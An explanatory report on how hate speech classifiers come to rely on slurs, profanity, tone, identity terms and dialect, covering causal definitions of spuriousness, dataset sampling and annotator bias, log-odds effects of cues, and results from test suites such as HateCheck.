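# Style cues in hate speech classifiers and whether causal or counterfactual training removes them

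## What hate speech classifiers should detect, and when style misleads them

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to attack people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator. Developers train them on posts that people have labelled, and the classifiers learn to use whatever in those posts helps predict the label. That often includes style cues, which are surface features of wording such as slurs, insults, profanity or a hostile tone. Style cues often accompany hate, but not always, as these short posts show (masks replace the slurs).

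| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Slur** | "Get these [slur]s out of our town." | "Proud [slur], married twenty years today." / "He called me a [slur] on the bus." |
| **No slur** | "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." | "The mosque on our street opens at noon." |

The polite stereotype in the lower left comes from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), which classes it as abuse because it implies inferiority without stating it. A classifier that relies on slurs handles the open attack and the remark about the mosque correctly. But it also flags the proud spouse and the person reporting an insult (false positives) and misses the polite stereotype (a false negative).

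Errors of the first kind have affected real users. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) concerns five people whose Facebook and Instagram posts Meta removed for containing slurs, although the posts used them self-referentially or positively. One was a video from India about a 19th-century revolutionary. It repeats a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed and now use with pride, and that is also part of the revolutionary's name. Meta concedes in *Slurs in Positive Context* that it removed all five posts in error and says it has restored them.

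### From text to decision

A typical classifier turns the words of a post into numbers, combines them using weights fitted to labelled examples during training, and produces a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually read the score as the probability that the post is hateful. Someone must then choose a threshold above which the post counts as hate. In *Policy Over Purpose*, a study of how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang (2026) set the threshold at 0.7 for one system's identity-attack score and 0.5 for another's.

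Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the system flags) and raises the false negative rate (the share of hateful posts that it misses). It doesn't help when the classifier scores a harmless post above a hateful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier gives the open attack 0.95, the proud spouse 0.85, the polite stereotype 0.20 and the mosque 0.02. Any threshold low enough to catch the stereotype also catches the proud spouse, and a threshold of 0.5 gets both wrong. Getting both right requires changing what the score depends on.

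### Hate speech and toxicity

A classifier's target depends on how its labels define hate speech, and definitions vary. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, found that 23 reported no definition, 71 borrowed one and 41 wrote their own. Barnes (2022), in *Hate Speech*, lists four possible bases for a definition: the harm the speech does, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it uses, and its bearing on human dignity. If the definition is based on the kinds of words used, slurs are part of the concept, so no slur can be a misleading cue.

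Most definitions of hate speech in this field don't depend on style. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares legal standards, platform policies and other frameworks and extracts two core conditions. The text must target people on the basis of a protected characteristic, and it must convey hostility or contempt toward them. The definition behind HateCheck, a set of test posts for hate speech classifiers, also excludes abuse that doesn't target a protected group, as *To Jev or Not?* (2026) paraphrases it. Swearing at a stranger over their parking is therefore not hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) similarly notes that personal attacks may have nothing to do with the victim's identity.

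Toxicity is a broader label than hate speech. Perspective API is a free comment-scoring service that many platforms adopted. Its description, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) treats hate speech as one part of toxicity, alongside offensive language that targets no group.

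Whether a cue is misleading depends largely on whether the label is toxicity or hate. Rudeness is part of what "toxic" means, so a toxicity classifier that raises its score for swearing is working as intended. If the label is hate, and hate is defined by target and intent, a rude tone is at most evidence. Hostile people often swear, but so do people who aren't hostile, such as football fans. *xList-Hate* treats tone as one sign of hostility among others, such as accusations and negative generalisations about a group. Perspective API offers separate scores for insult, profanity and identity attack. Its general toxicity score depends on tone for good reason, but a moderator who uses that score to look for hate will be relying on tone too.

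Intent is harder to establish than target. In the *Web(er) of Hate* survey, 60% of the reported definitions name the basis for the hate, such as an identity or group membership, and only 36% refer to intent. The guidelines for one dataset covered in *To Jev or Not?* treat hate as intentional but include the caveat that intent can be difficult to infer. Annotators have little besides the text, so they use tone as a clue to what the author meant. Barnes compares a slogan demanding that Arabs leave France with the milder but roughly equivalent statement that only French nationals should occupy the country. Many readers will find the milder version odious and many will not, so a dataset of their votes will partly reflect wording as well as judgements about hate.

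### Explicit, implicit and coded hate

Hate speech can be explicit, using slurs or open attacks, or implicit, relying on stereotype, sarcasm or coded language. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) sort abusive language by this distinction and by whether the abuse targets an individual or a whole category of people. They compare the explicit-implicit distinction to the difference between what a word denotes and what it connotes. They also caution that abusive terms appear in colloquial use and in the speech of people who are themselves victims of abuse, so their presence should not be the only criterion for labeling text abusive.

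Researchers define explicit and implicit hate speech differently. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) uses keywords, so abuse is explicit if it contains slurs or profanity and implicit if it doesn't. It labels harmless posts that contain these words "non-abusive use of keywords". The 2025 taxonomy uses directness. A post that demands the expulsion of a religious group in plain English, without slurs or profanity, is explicit under the 2025 taxonomy but implicit under the keyword definition. Anyone who trains a classifier on explicit hate and tests it on implicit hate needs to know which definition the dataset uses, because some posts labelled implicit under the keyword definition are quite blunt.

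The hardest implicit cases are dogwhistles. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) divides them into overt and covert. An overt dogwhistle carries a second, coded message for part of the audience while everyone else hears something ordinary. Saul's example is George W. Bush's 2003 phrase "wonder-working power", which fundamentalist Christians could recognise as a reference to the power of Christ. A covert dogwhistle works on people who do not notice it. The best-known case is a 1988 campaign advertisement about a convict who committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race but showed a photograph of the man, who was black. Campaign data show that racially resentful voters were more likely to favour George H. W. Bush the more they saw of the advertisement, and that this link weakened once Jesse Jackson publicly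 called it racist.

Neither example has to count as hate speech, but they show a limit of text classifiers. The racial content of the 1988 advertisement was in the picture and in the audience's attitudes, so even a better classifier could not have detected it from the words alone.

### A small causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what, with an arrow running from each cause to its effects. For a social media post, six parts are enough:

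- platform → author's intent, target, style
- author's intent, target, style → text
- author's intent, target → label

The first line reflects differences in platforms' users and rules. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026), which builds a detection method on a related graph, notes that writers often shift from explicit to veiled wording to get past moderation. The third line defines hate by target and intent, and has no arrow from style to label.

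Style and label can still be correlated in the data, because the platform influences both. For example, on a lax forum, many users might hate some group and nearly everyone might swear, while a strict forum has little hate or swearing. In the pooled posts, swearing predicts hate, even if within each forum the people who swear are no more hateful than those who don't. The platform is then a confounder, a factor that creates a correlation between a cue and the label by influencing both.

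An intervention changes one part of the graph and leaves everything that is not downstream of it unchanged, for instance by setting the style to "polite" while keeping the intent and target the same. A counterfactual describes what would have happened to one particular post under such a change, such as whether its label would have been different if the same author, with the same intent and target, had written it politely. In the graph above, the label would never have changed. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls it counterfactual invariance when an intervention on a feature leaves the label of every example unchanged. Similarly, a classifier is counterfactually invariant if its prediction stays the same when only the spurious cue changes.

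Omitting an arrow from text to label is an assumption that is hard to defend for real datasets. Eisenstein points out that we can think of the writer as having the label in mind, so that the label shapes the text, or of the annotator as choosing a label after reading the text, whatever the writer intended. The second view requires an arrow from text to label, which means style affects the label through the text. This view clearly fits toxicity as Perspective API defines it, which concerns a comment's perceived impact. It also fits the recorded label for hate, even if the true label depends only on intent.

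### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers call a cue spurious for different reasons. It may be *unstable*, meaning that its correlation with the label does not hold on other platforms or at other times; *non-causal*, meaning that changing it would not change the label; or *disallowed*, meaning that a policy forbids using it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on the causal meaning, which is the standard one in statistics. Failure to generalise was a reason in 126 papers and harm in 80, and some papers included more than one reason.

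Cues that don't cause a label often also have an unstable correlation with it. Eisenstein imagines restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. Praised pizza and criticized sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticized pizza and praised sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Yet swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a review would not change its verdict, and among people with other tastes α could be zero or negative. Eisenstein argues that such frequencies vary between settings more readily than word meanings do, so non-causal cues are unlikely to be dependable.

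Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the causal meaning more precise with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** given a post that contains the word and has the label, the chance that the label would change if another word took its place.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** given a post that has neither the word nor the label, the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

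They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that almost every word is somewhat spurious by this measure, because context can override the effect of nearly any word. The more useful distinction is between irrelevant features, with low PN and low PS, and necessary ones, with high PN and low PS. A film director's name in a review is irrelevant to the verdict. The word "not" is often necessary to a sentence's meaning but doesn't determine it alone.

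Slurs, profanity and identity terms come out differently on each test when the label is hate:

| | Unstable? | Non-causal? | Disallowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slur** | Yes, where a group has reclaimed it | Often not | Only in certain uses |
| **Profanity** | Yes | Mostly | Unless it targets a protected group |
| **Identity term** | Often not | Only as to which group | Yes, when it is a mere mention |

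Profanity is the easiest style cue to call spurious, because adding a swear word to a complaint about a late bus doesn't make it hateful. How well swearing predicts hate depends on how much people in a given community swear about everything else. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy covers cursing that targets people for a protected characteristic, but not ordinary swearing.

Identity terms are a less straightforward case. Bell and Wang observe that many minority groups attract a large share of online abuse, so the correlation between naming them and toxicity is stable across settings. A classifier that uses this correlation still does harm, because it penalises innocent mentions of gay people or Muslims. Under the causal test, deleting every reference to a group usually removes the target and therefore the hate, so some reference, open or implied, is necessary. Swapping one protected group for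 another usually doesn't change whether the text is hateful, but it could under one dataset's guidelines, which restrict hate to vulnerable or marginalised targets.

Slurs are the hardest words to classify as spurious or genuine cues, because their meaning varies between communities and changes over time. One word for LGBTQ+ people was mainly a slur for most of the twentieth century but is now, in many western places, mainly a neutral name for an identity. Meta's policy removes slurs by default but makes exceptions for people who condemn or report them, or who use them about themselves or in an empowering way. A list of forbidden features can't express this rule, because it depends on how the slur is used. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) sorts words into spurious and genuine in order to drop the spurious ones, but slurs fit neither category because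 the same slur can be hateful in one use and not in another.

### When the slur is the attack

The argument for counting slurs as genuine cues is that using one can itself express hate, beyond being good evidence of it. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, holds that a speaker who uses a slur as a weapon expresses contempt for people because of their group, and by doing so treats them as lesser. Replacing the slur with the neutral name for the group removes the contempt but leaves the literal truth of the sentence unchanged, because both terms refer to the same people.

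Jeshion distinguishes this act, derogation, from any offence that people take. In Jeshion's thought experiment, two homophobic friends are alone with a man they believe to be gay. He barely understands English, has never heard the slur they use, and will never meet anyone who associates anything with it. One of the friends calls him by the slur. Nobody takes offence or ever could, but the speaker has still derogated him. If that is right, the style cue in "You are a [slur]" is the whole attack, and the causal graph needs an arrow from style to label. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* also supports this view, since it covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are.

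According to Jeshion, an expletive placed directly before a neutral group name, or a contemptuous tone of voice, has essentially the same effect as a slur. Such expletives are the exception to the conclusion about profanity, and a classifier that had learned to ignore all swearing would miss them.

Stojnić and Lepore (2025) argue in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* that the sting of a slur comes from the word's sound and spelling and the associations these trigger, not from its meaning. The sting survives negation, reported speech and even bare quotation, where a word's meaning normally has no such effect. It also remains when speakers use a slur and deny, without contradicting themselves, any particular belief about the group. Even strings of letters that only happen to resemble a slur can carry the sting. A doughnut company in Australia had to withdraw an advertisement in which two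 doughnuts replaced letters of "congratulations", because part of the altered word matched a racial slur.

Jeshion replies that one theory can use several mechanisms, with contempt explaining the attack and associations explaining why a mere mention still hurts. This seems the more useful view for designing classifiers, because it separates a text's impact on readers from whether its writer attacked anyone. "He called me a [slur] on the bus" may well hurt a reader, so there is some reason for a toxicity score that tracks perceived impact to rise. But the person who wrote it attacked no one, so a hate score should stay low. Jeshion regards reclaimed uses as additional senses that the word has acquired, so a classifier has to work out which sense is meant, often with no information about who is speaking.

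No single rule for handling slurs works for every post. "Get these [slur]s out of our town" is still hateful when the slur is replaced with the group's ordinary name, but "You are a [slur]" may become a plain statement of someone's religion. Training a classifier to give the same score before and after the replacement is therefore right for the first post but wrong for the second.

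## How training data teaches a classifier to treat slurs and tone as hate

Standard training fits a classifier to minimise its average error on the training data. If most training posts with a slur are labelled "hateful", raising the score for the slur reduces that error, so the classifier learns to do so. How strongly slurs and tone predict the label depends on where the posts came from and what the annotators knew about the people who wrote them.

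### Finding enough hate to learn from

Abuse is rare in a random sample. The researchers who built the Founta dataset, a 2018 collection of tweets, estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At the lower figure, someone who labels 10,000 random tweets would find about ten abusive ones. Dataset builders therefore look for abuse by searching for keywords, picking topics that attract hostile comments, or collecting posts from hostile forums such as Stormfront, a white nationalist site.

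*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six datasets by training the same simple text classifier on each. It distinguishes boosted random samples, which start from random posts and add some that are likely to be abusive, from biased samples, in which the creators' choice of search terms or pages largely determines the topics. The F1 scores in the table range from 0 to 100 and are high only when a classifier finds most of the abusive posts and raises few false alarms.

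| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts that contain an abusive word | F1 on its own posts | F1 on Founta posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 | 85.8 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 | – |
| Razavi (mixed) | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| Warner (mixed) | Biased | 51.3% | 71.8 | 55.7 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Biased | 44.4% | 80.5 | 60.9 |
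| Kumar (Facebook) | Biased | 32.7% | 70.4 | 65.9 |

A classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 on the Waseem dataset, by far the most widely used of the six at the time, even though relatively few of its abusive posts contain abusive words. With fewer of these easy cues, the classifier would be expected to do worse. But many tweets in the dataset discuss whether women should be football commentators, a subject that attracts sexist remarks, so the topic itself provides cues. The words most strongly associated with abuse include "commentator", "football" and "announcer", whereas in the Founta dataset the top ten are all slurs, swear words or insults.

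Wiegand and colleagues ran the Waseem-trained classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers judged at most 5% to be abusive. Deleting 25 topic words from the Waseem dataset lowered the F1 on that dataset from 80.5 to 74.7. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well on it by recognising one person's writing habits.

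The six datasets differ in platform, definition of abuse and sampling, so the table can't show how much sampling alone matters. The football test is better evidence because it shows one classifier making a specific error that the search terms explain.

Sampling closer to random removes the odd topic words, but it leaves swearing and slurs as the best predictors of the label. About three-quarters of the abusive posts in the Kaggle and Founta data contain an abusive word, so a classifier trained on either dataset gains little from learning subtler cues. Biased samples contain more implicit abuse, but a classifier can often identify it by topic. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue in *Implicitly abusive language* that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn and that their design has to change.

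Keyword searches can also skew a dataset towards one dialect. The Davidson dataset, a 2017 collection of about 25,000 tweets, came from a search for terms in a crowdsourced hate speech lexicon. Some of those terms are common in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, and people tweet them far more often than the rest of the lexicon. The search therefore returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect, many of them harmless.

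### Labels from people who do not know the speaker

Annotators usually see the text of a post and nothing about its author. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined how this affects the labels given to tweets in African American English. They used a model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in the dialect. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

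Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the classifier trained on the Founta dataset, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Perspective API showed the same tendency in 2019, when it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave 95% to an equivalent in African American English that contains a mild swear word.

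The large gaps in these results are for offensive and abusive language, although the results are often cited as bias in hate speech detection. The "hate speech" label in the Davidson dataset had almost no correlation with African American English (−0.06), and the classifier wrongly called tweets hateful less often when they were in African American English (0.8%) than in white-aligned English (3.8%). The Founta classifier made this error more often for African American English (1.7%) than for white-aligned English (0.8%).

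Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a racial gap in which tweets were classified as hate. They trained a word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language resembles that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets as hate. For the classifier trained on the Founta dataset, the figures were 11.1% and 6.1%. Nobody had labelled these tweets for hate, so the comparison can't show how many of the classifications were wrong.

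Part of the gap comes from one word, a respelled form of an anti-Black slur that many African Americans use innocuously. It was fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing this form, the Founta-trained classifier labelled 91% of the black-aligned tweets and 93% of the white-aligned ones as hate, a slight reversal of the gap. In effect, it had learned to treat the word as hate speech whoever used it. But among tweets containing a common misogynistic insult, it labelled black-aligned tweets as hate 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, so other features of the dialect or the tweets must also have affected its labels.

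In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested word choice more directly, using BERT, a language model that takes context into account. They replaced the swear words or slurs in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Training data | Label | Original tweets | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
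| Founta | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |

Tweets with any of four grammatical features typical of the dialect received much the same labels as the rest, but Harris and colleagues did not compare them with the same sentences in standard grammar. The substitutions were also imperfect, since only 78% of 50 hand-checked tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Still, a fall from 27.9% to 5.5% is hard to explain unless the classifier relied on the words themselves.

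Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing more about the speaker changes the labels. They asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. Crowdworkers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

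The experiment shows that the label depends on information missing from the text, but it doesn't show that the lower figures are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Most of this evidence is several years old, and the classifiers are simple by current standards. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of automated moderation, still relies on both 2019 studies for its account of dialect.

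Annotators also disagree in ways that more context would not resolve. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large collection of rated comments, includes information about its annotators, such as their race. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) finds that the cues associated with higher hate ratings in this corpus differ with the annotator's race, but cautions against treating these differences as fixed traits of racial groups. Yang (2024), in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, reports that Black annotators and others responded differently to comments containing an anti-Black slur, but the method can't show which group rated them more harshly.

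Most datasets reduce such disagreement to one label per post, often by majority vote. A classifier trained on those labels learns the majority's reading. Recruiting annotators from the groups that slurs target would help with some reclaimed uses, but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within those groups too.

### Group names in toxic comments

Classifiers can learn to associate neutral names for groups with hate, as they do with slurs. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

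The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about a tenth of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. "Homosexual" (0.8% of toxic comments, 0.2% overall) and "queer" (0.30% and 0.06%) were also over-represented, but "feminist" and "atheist" were not. The classifier had too few non-toxic examples of the over-represented words to learn when they are harmless.

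More recent language models trained on this kind of data still depend on group names. *UNMASK* (2026) measures how much word patterns affect BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites. Terms for sexual orientation changed the predicted probability of toxicity by almost 50 percentage points, and religious keywords by about 43. Derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, at about 66 points. *UNMASK* calls all of these patterns spurious, which is too strict for "idiot", because an insult is good evidence of toxicity.

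### How one correlation produces both kinds of error

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, state a formula for how far a cue moves a classifier's score. It uses log-odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Applied to hate speech, the formula reads:

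**classifier's log-odds = log-odds from content alone + ln[P(cue given hate) / P(cue given no hate)]**

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which says that new evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely that evidence is under each label. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The formula assumes that the classifier has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. It also assumes that cue and content are independent given the label, meaning that among hateful posts, the slur is equally likely to appear whatever the content, and the same holds among harmless posts.

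Suppose that a slur appears in 30% of the hateful posts in a training set and 3% of the harmless ones. Its presence multiplies the odds by 10, which adds ln(10) = 2.30 to the log-odds. Its absence also counts as evidence. The slur is missing from 70% of hateful posts and 97% of harmless ones, so its absence adds ln(0.70/0.97) = −0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, both of these posts get the wrong verdict:

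| Post | Probability from content alone | Slur | Change in log-odds | Final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as a reclaimed use | 0.10 | Present | +2.30 | 0.53 | Hateful |
| Implicitly hateful | 0.55 | Absent | −0.33 | 0.47 | Not hateful |

Based on content alone, the odds that the harmless post is hateful are 1 to 9, but the slur raises them to 10 to 9. The classifier now ranks it above the hateful post, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

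A cue can cause false positives but hardly any false negatives. In Dixon and colleagues' figures, "gay" was nearly 13 times as frequent in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so its presence would add about 2.5 to the log-odds that a comment is toxic. Its absence would subtract only about 0.03, because 97% of toxic comments didn't contain the word.

The absence of a cue can make a classifier miss much hate only if the cue is common among hateful posts. In the Kaggle dataset, 76.9% of abusive posts contain at least one abusive word. If 5% of harmless posts did too (an invented figure), the absence of such words would subtract 1.41 from a post's log-odds of being abusive, enough to lower its probability from 0.80 to 0.49. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (2025) reports errors of this sort and infers that its model relies heavily on charged language to identify hate speech.

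A classifier that makes these adjustments is fitting its training data correctly. If the assumptions hold, 53% of the training posts with that content and a slur are labelled hateful, and ignoring the slur would raise the average error. The adjustment becomes a mistake where the correlation is different. On a forum where people have reclaimed the slur and it appears equally often in hateful and harmless posts, the correct adjustment is zero, but the classifier still adds 2.30. "Hate" in the formula means whatever the annotators labelled as hate, so if they misread a dialect, their errors affect the ratio.

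The independence assumption is doubtful for slurs. The content of "Proud [slur], married twenty years today" makes a reclaimed use likely, while that of "Get these [slur]s out of our town" doesn't. Without the assumption, the ratio has to compare hateful and harmless posts with the same content, and the slur may then count for much less in the first post than in the second. A classifier that uses context could learn this difference if its training data include enough correctly labeled reclaimed uses. A simple word-based classifier is much less able to learn it, because it gives each word or short phrase one fixed weight.

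Matton and colleagues use the formula to justify averaging a model's scores over edited copies of a text. They tested this method on maths grading and occupation prediction, but not on hate speech. For hate speech, the formula is best read as a first approximation of how a cue shifts scores on average.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

A larger sample from the same source makes the estimates of 30% and 3% more precise but leaves their ratio at 10, so the amount the classifier adds for the slur gets closer to 2.30. The classifier may also learn the content of posts better, but the slur remains as informative as before, and nothing in training leads the classifier to discount it.

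Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, to a classifier's training data. The passages contained identity terms that were over-represented in toxic comments, and they added enough to make each term about as likely to be in a toxic comment as any other word. A rough calculation from their percentages suggests that "gay" alone needed about 3,200 passages. For comparison, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages from the same articles.

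Dixon and colleagues then tested the classifiers on made-up sentences, half of them toxic, that named different groups. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the targeted passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. These changes are small, but each figure is an average over ten training runs, and only the additions that altered the correlation helped.

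The comparison by Wiegand and colleagues supports this. Kaggle is the largest of their six datasets, with 312,737 posts. A classifier trained on it scored an F1 of 85.8 on the Founta tweets, which contain a similar share of explicit abuse, but only 60.3 on the Waseem tweets, where most of the abuse is implicit. A classifier trained on the Founta dataset, which is less than a fifth the size of Kaggle, scored slightly higher on the Waseem tweets, at 64.8.

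Adding only hateful posts creates a different problem. Suppose that 1% of the posts on a platform are hateful and that, as before, the slur appears in 30% of hateful posts and 3% of harmless ones. Then about one in eleven posts with the slur is hateful. If researchers add hateful posts until they make up half of the dataset, that proportion rises to ten in eleven. This raises the log-odds of hate by about 4.6 for every post, and a developer who knows the true rate of hate can correct for it by raising the threshold. The extra 2.30 for the slur applies only to posts that contain it, so a higher threshold doesn't remove it.

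### How target group and platform shift the correlation

The wording of hate speech depends on whom it attacks. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, 2022) built separate collections of hate speech against ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, and white people. Each collection drew equally on the same four datasets, so that differences between collections would reflect the target more than the source. They trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all of them. F1 for finding hate was often above 70 when the training and test posts targeted the same group, and often below 40 when they targeted different groups.

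The kind of group targeted mattered most. Classifiers trained on hate about race or religion did particularly badly on hate about gender and sexuality. They did less badly when trained on race and tested on religion, or the reverse, perhaps because hateful writers often conflate the two, as with Muslims and Arabs. Whether the target group was dominant or marginalised mattered less, although some theorists regard hate against dominant groups as fundamentally different.

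Yoder and colleagues also listed the words most typical of hate against each group. Many are slurs, but others are ordinary words with a particular history, such as "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier trained on anti-Muslim hate is unlikely to learn that "oven" can be threatening.

The mix of targets therefore changes the ratio in the formula. For example, a slur might appear in 40% of hateful posts about group A, none about group B, and 3% of harmless posts. If three-quarters of the hateful posts attack group A, the slur appears in 30% of hateful posts overall and adds 2.30 to a post's score. If a quarter do, it appears in 10% and adds 1.20. With the first mix, the classifier also subtracts 0.33 from the score of every hateful post about group B for lacking a slur that nobody uses against that group.

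Large language models show a related problem even when they do well overall. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) took hateful sentences from HateCheck and changed only the group that each one named. Four language models scored above 95% on HateCheck as a whole (averaging their accuracy on hateful and harmless posts), but changing the group reversed their verdicts on 0.9% (MiniMax) to 10.5% (Hy4) of the hateful sentences. The sentences were otherwise identical, so the differences can't come from how people usually write about each group.

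Platforms shift the correlation as well, because hate on different platforms tends to target different groups in different styles, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Take a lax and a strict forum again, this time with invented numbers, and suppose that a dataset draws 1,000 posts from each:

| | Hateful posts | Hateful posts that swear | Harmless posts | Harmless posts that swear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
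| **Lax forum** | 400 | 200 (50%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| **Strict forum** | 20 | 1 (5%) | 980 | 49 (5%) |
| **Pooled** | 420 | 201 (48%) | 1,580 | 349 (22%) |

Swearing doesn't help predict hate within either forum, but in the pooled data it more than doubles the odds of hate. A classifier that doesn't know which forum a post came from will therefore add 0.77 to the log-odds of hate for any post that contains swearing. Training with the forum's name as an extra input would remove the link in this example. Real platforms are harder to correct for because the confounder in Zhao and colleagues' graph also covers moderation policies, user demographics and the political atmosphere, and these can change while the platform's name stays the same.

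## How dependence on style is measured

Researchers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are posts from the same source that they set aside before training. A classifier that relies on slurs can do well on this test, because slurs predict the label in the held-out posts as well as in the training posts. If the held-out data contain 500 hateful posts and 500 harmless ones, the slur that appears in 30% of hateful posts and 3% of harmless ones will appear in 150 and 15 of them. Treating the slur as proof of hate then gives the right answer for 91% of the posts that contain it. On the forum that has reclaimed the slur, where it is equally common in both kinds of post, the same rule is right only half the time, and the held-out score does not measure this drop.

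A test for dependence on style needs posts that don't have the label their style usually goes with. Researchers write these posts themselves, select them from existing data or create them by editing.

### Functional test suites

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains 3,728 short English posts that test 29 functions, or specific things a classifier should get right. According to *Learning from the Worst* (2020), 18 functions cover kinds of hate and 11 cover harmless posts that resemble hate, and the designers chose them after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 NGO workers. The harmless posts include reclaimed slurs, swearing that attacks no group, and counter-speech that quotes hate to condemn it. Some of the hateful posts, such as implied insults, contain no slurs or swear words. A classifier that equates slurs with hate should fail on both the reclaimed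 slurs and the implied insults, which HateCheck scores separately.

In the original tests, Perspective API had fewer weaknesses than the research models, but *Lost in Moderation* recounts that it still struggled with counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs. Four years later, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models on HateCheck, using several definitions of hate speech. The table shows the average share of posts each model got wrong.

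| Type of post | Correct label | Llama-3 | Flan-T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 93.8% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 70.7% | 48.3% | Under 24% |
| Abuse of an individual | Not hateful | 62.1% | 44.4% | 33.6% |
| Swearing | Not hateful | 5.7% | 26.2% | Under 24% |
| Implied insult to a group | Hateful | Under 6% | 28.9% | 42.5% |
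| Slur used as an attack | Hateful | Under 6% | Under 20% | 39.0% |

Error rates for each type of post show patterns that a single accuracy figure would hide. Llama-3 rarely flagged harmless swearing, so a general reaction to rude words can't explain its errors on quoted hate and reclaimed slurs. It seems to flag almost anything that repeats hateful language. Mistral missed 39% of the posts that use a slur as an attack, so it doesn't treat every slur as hate.

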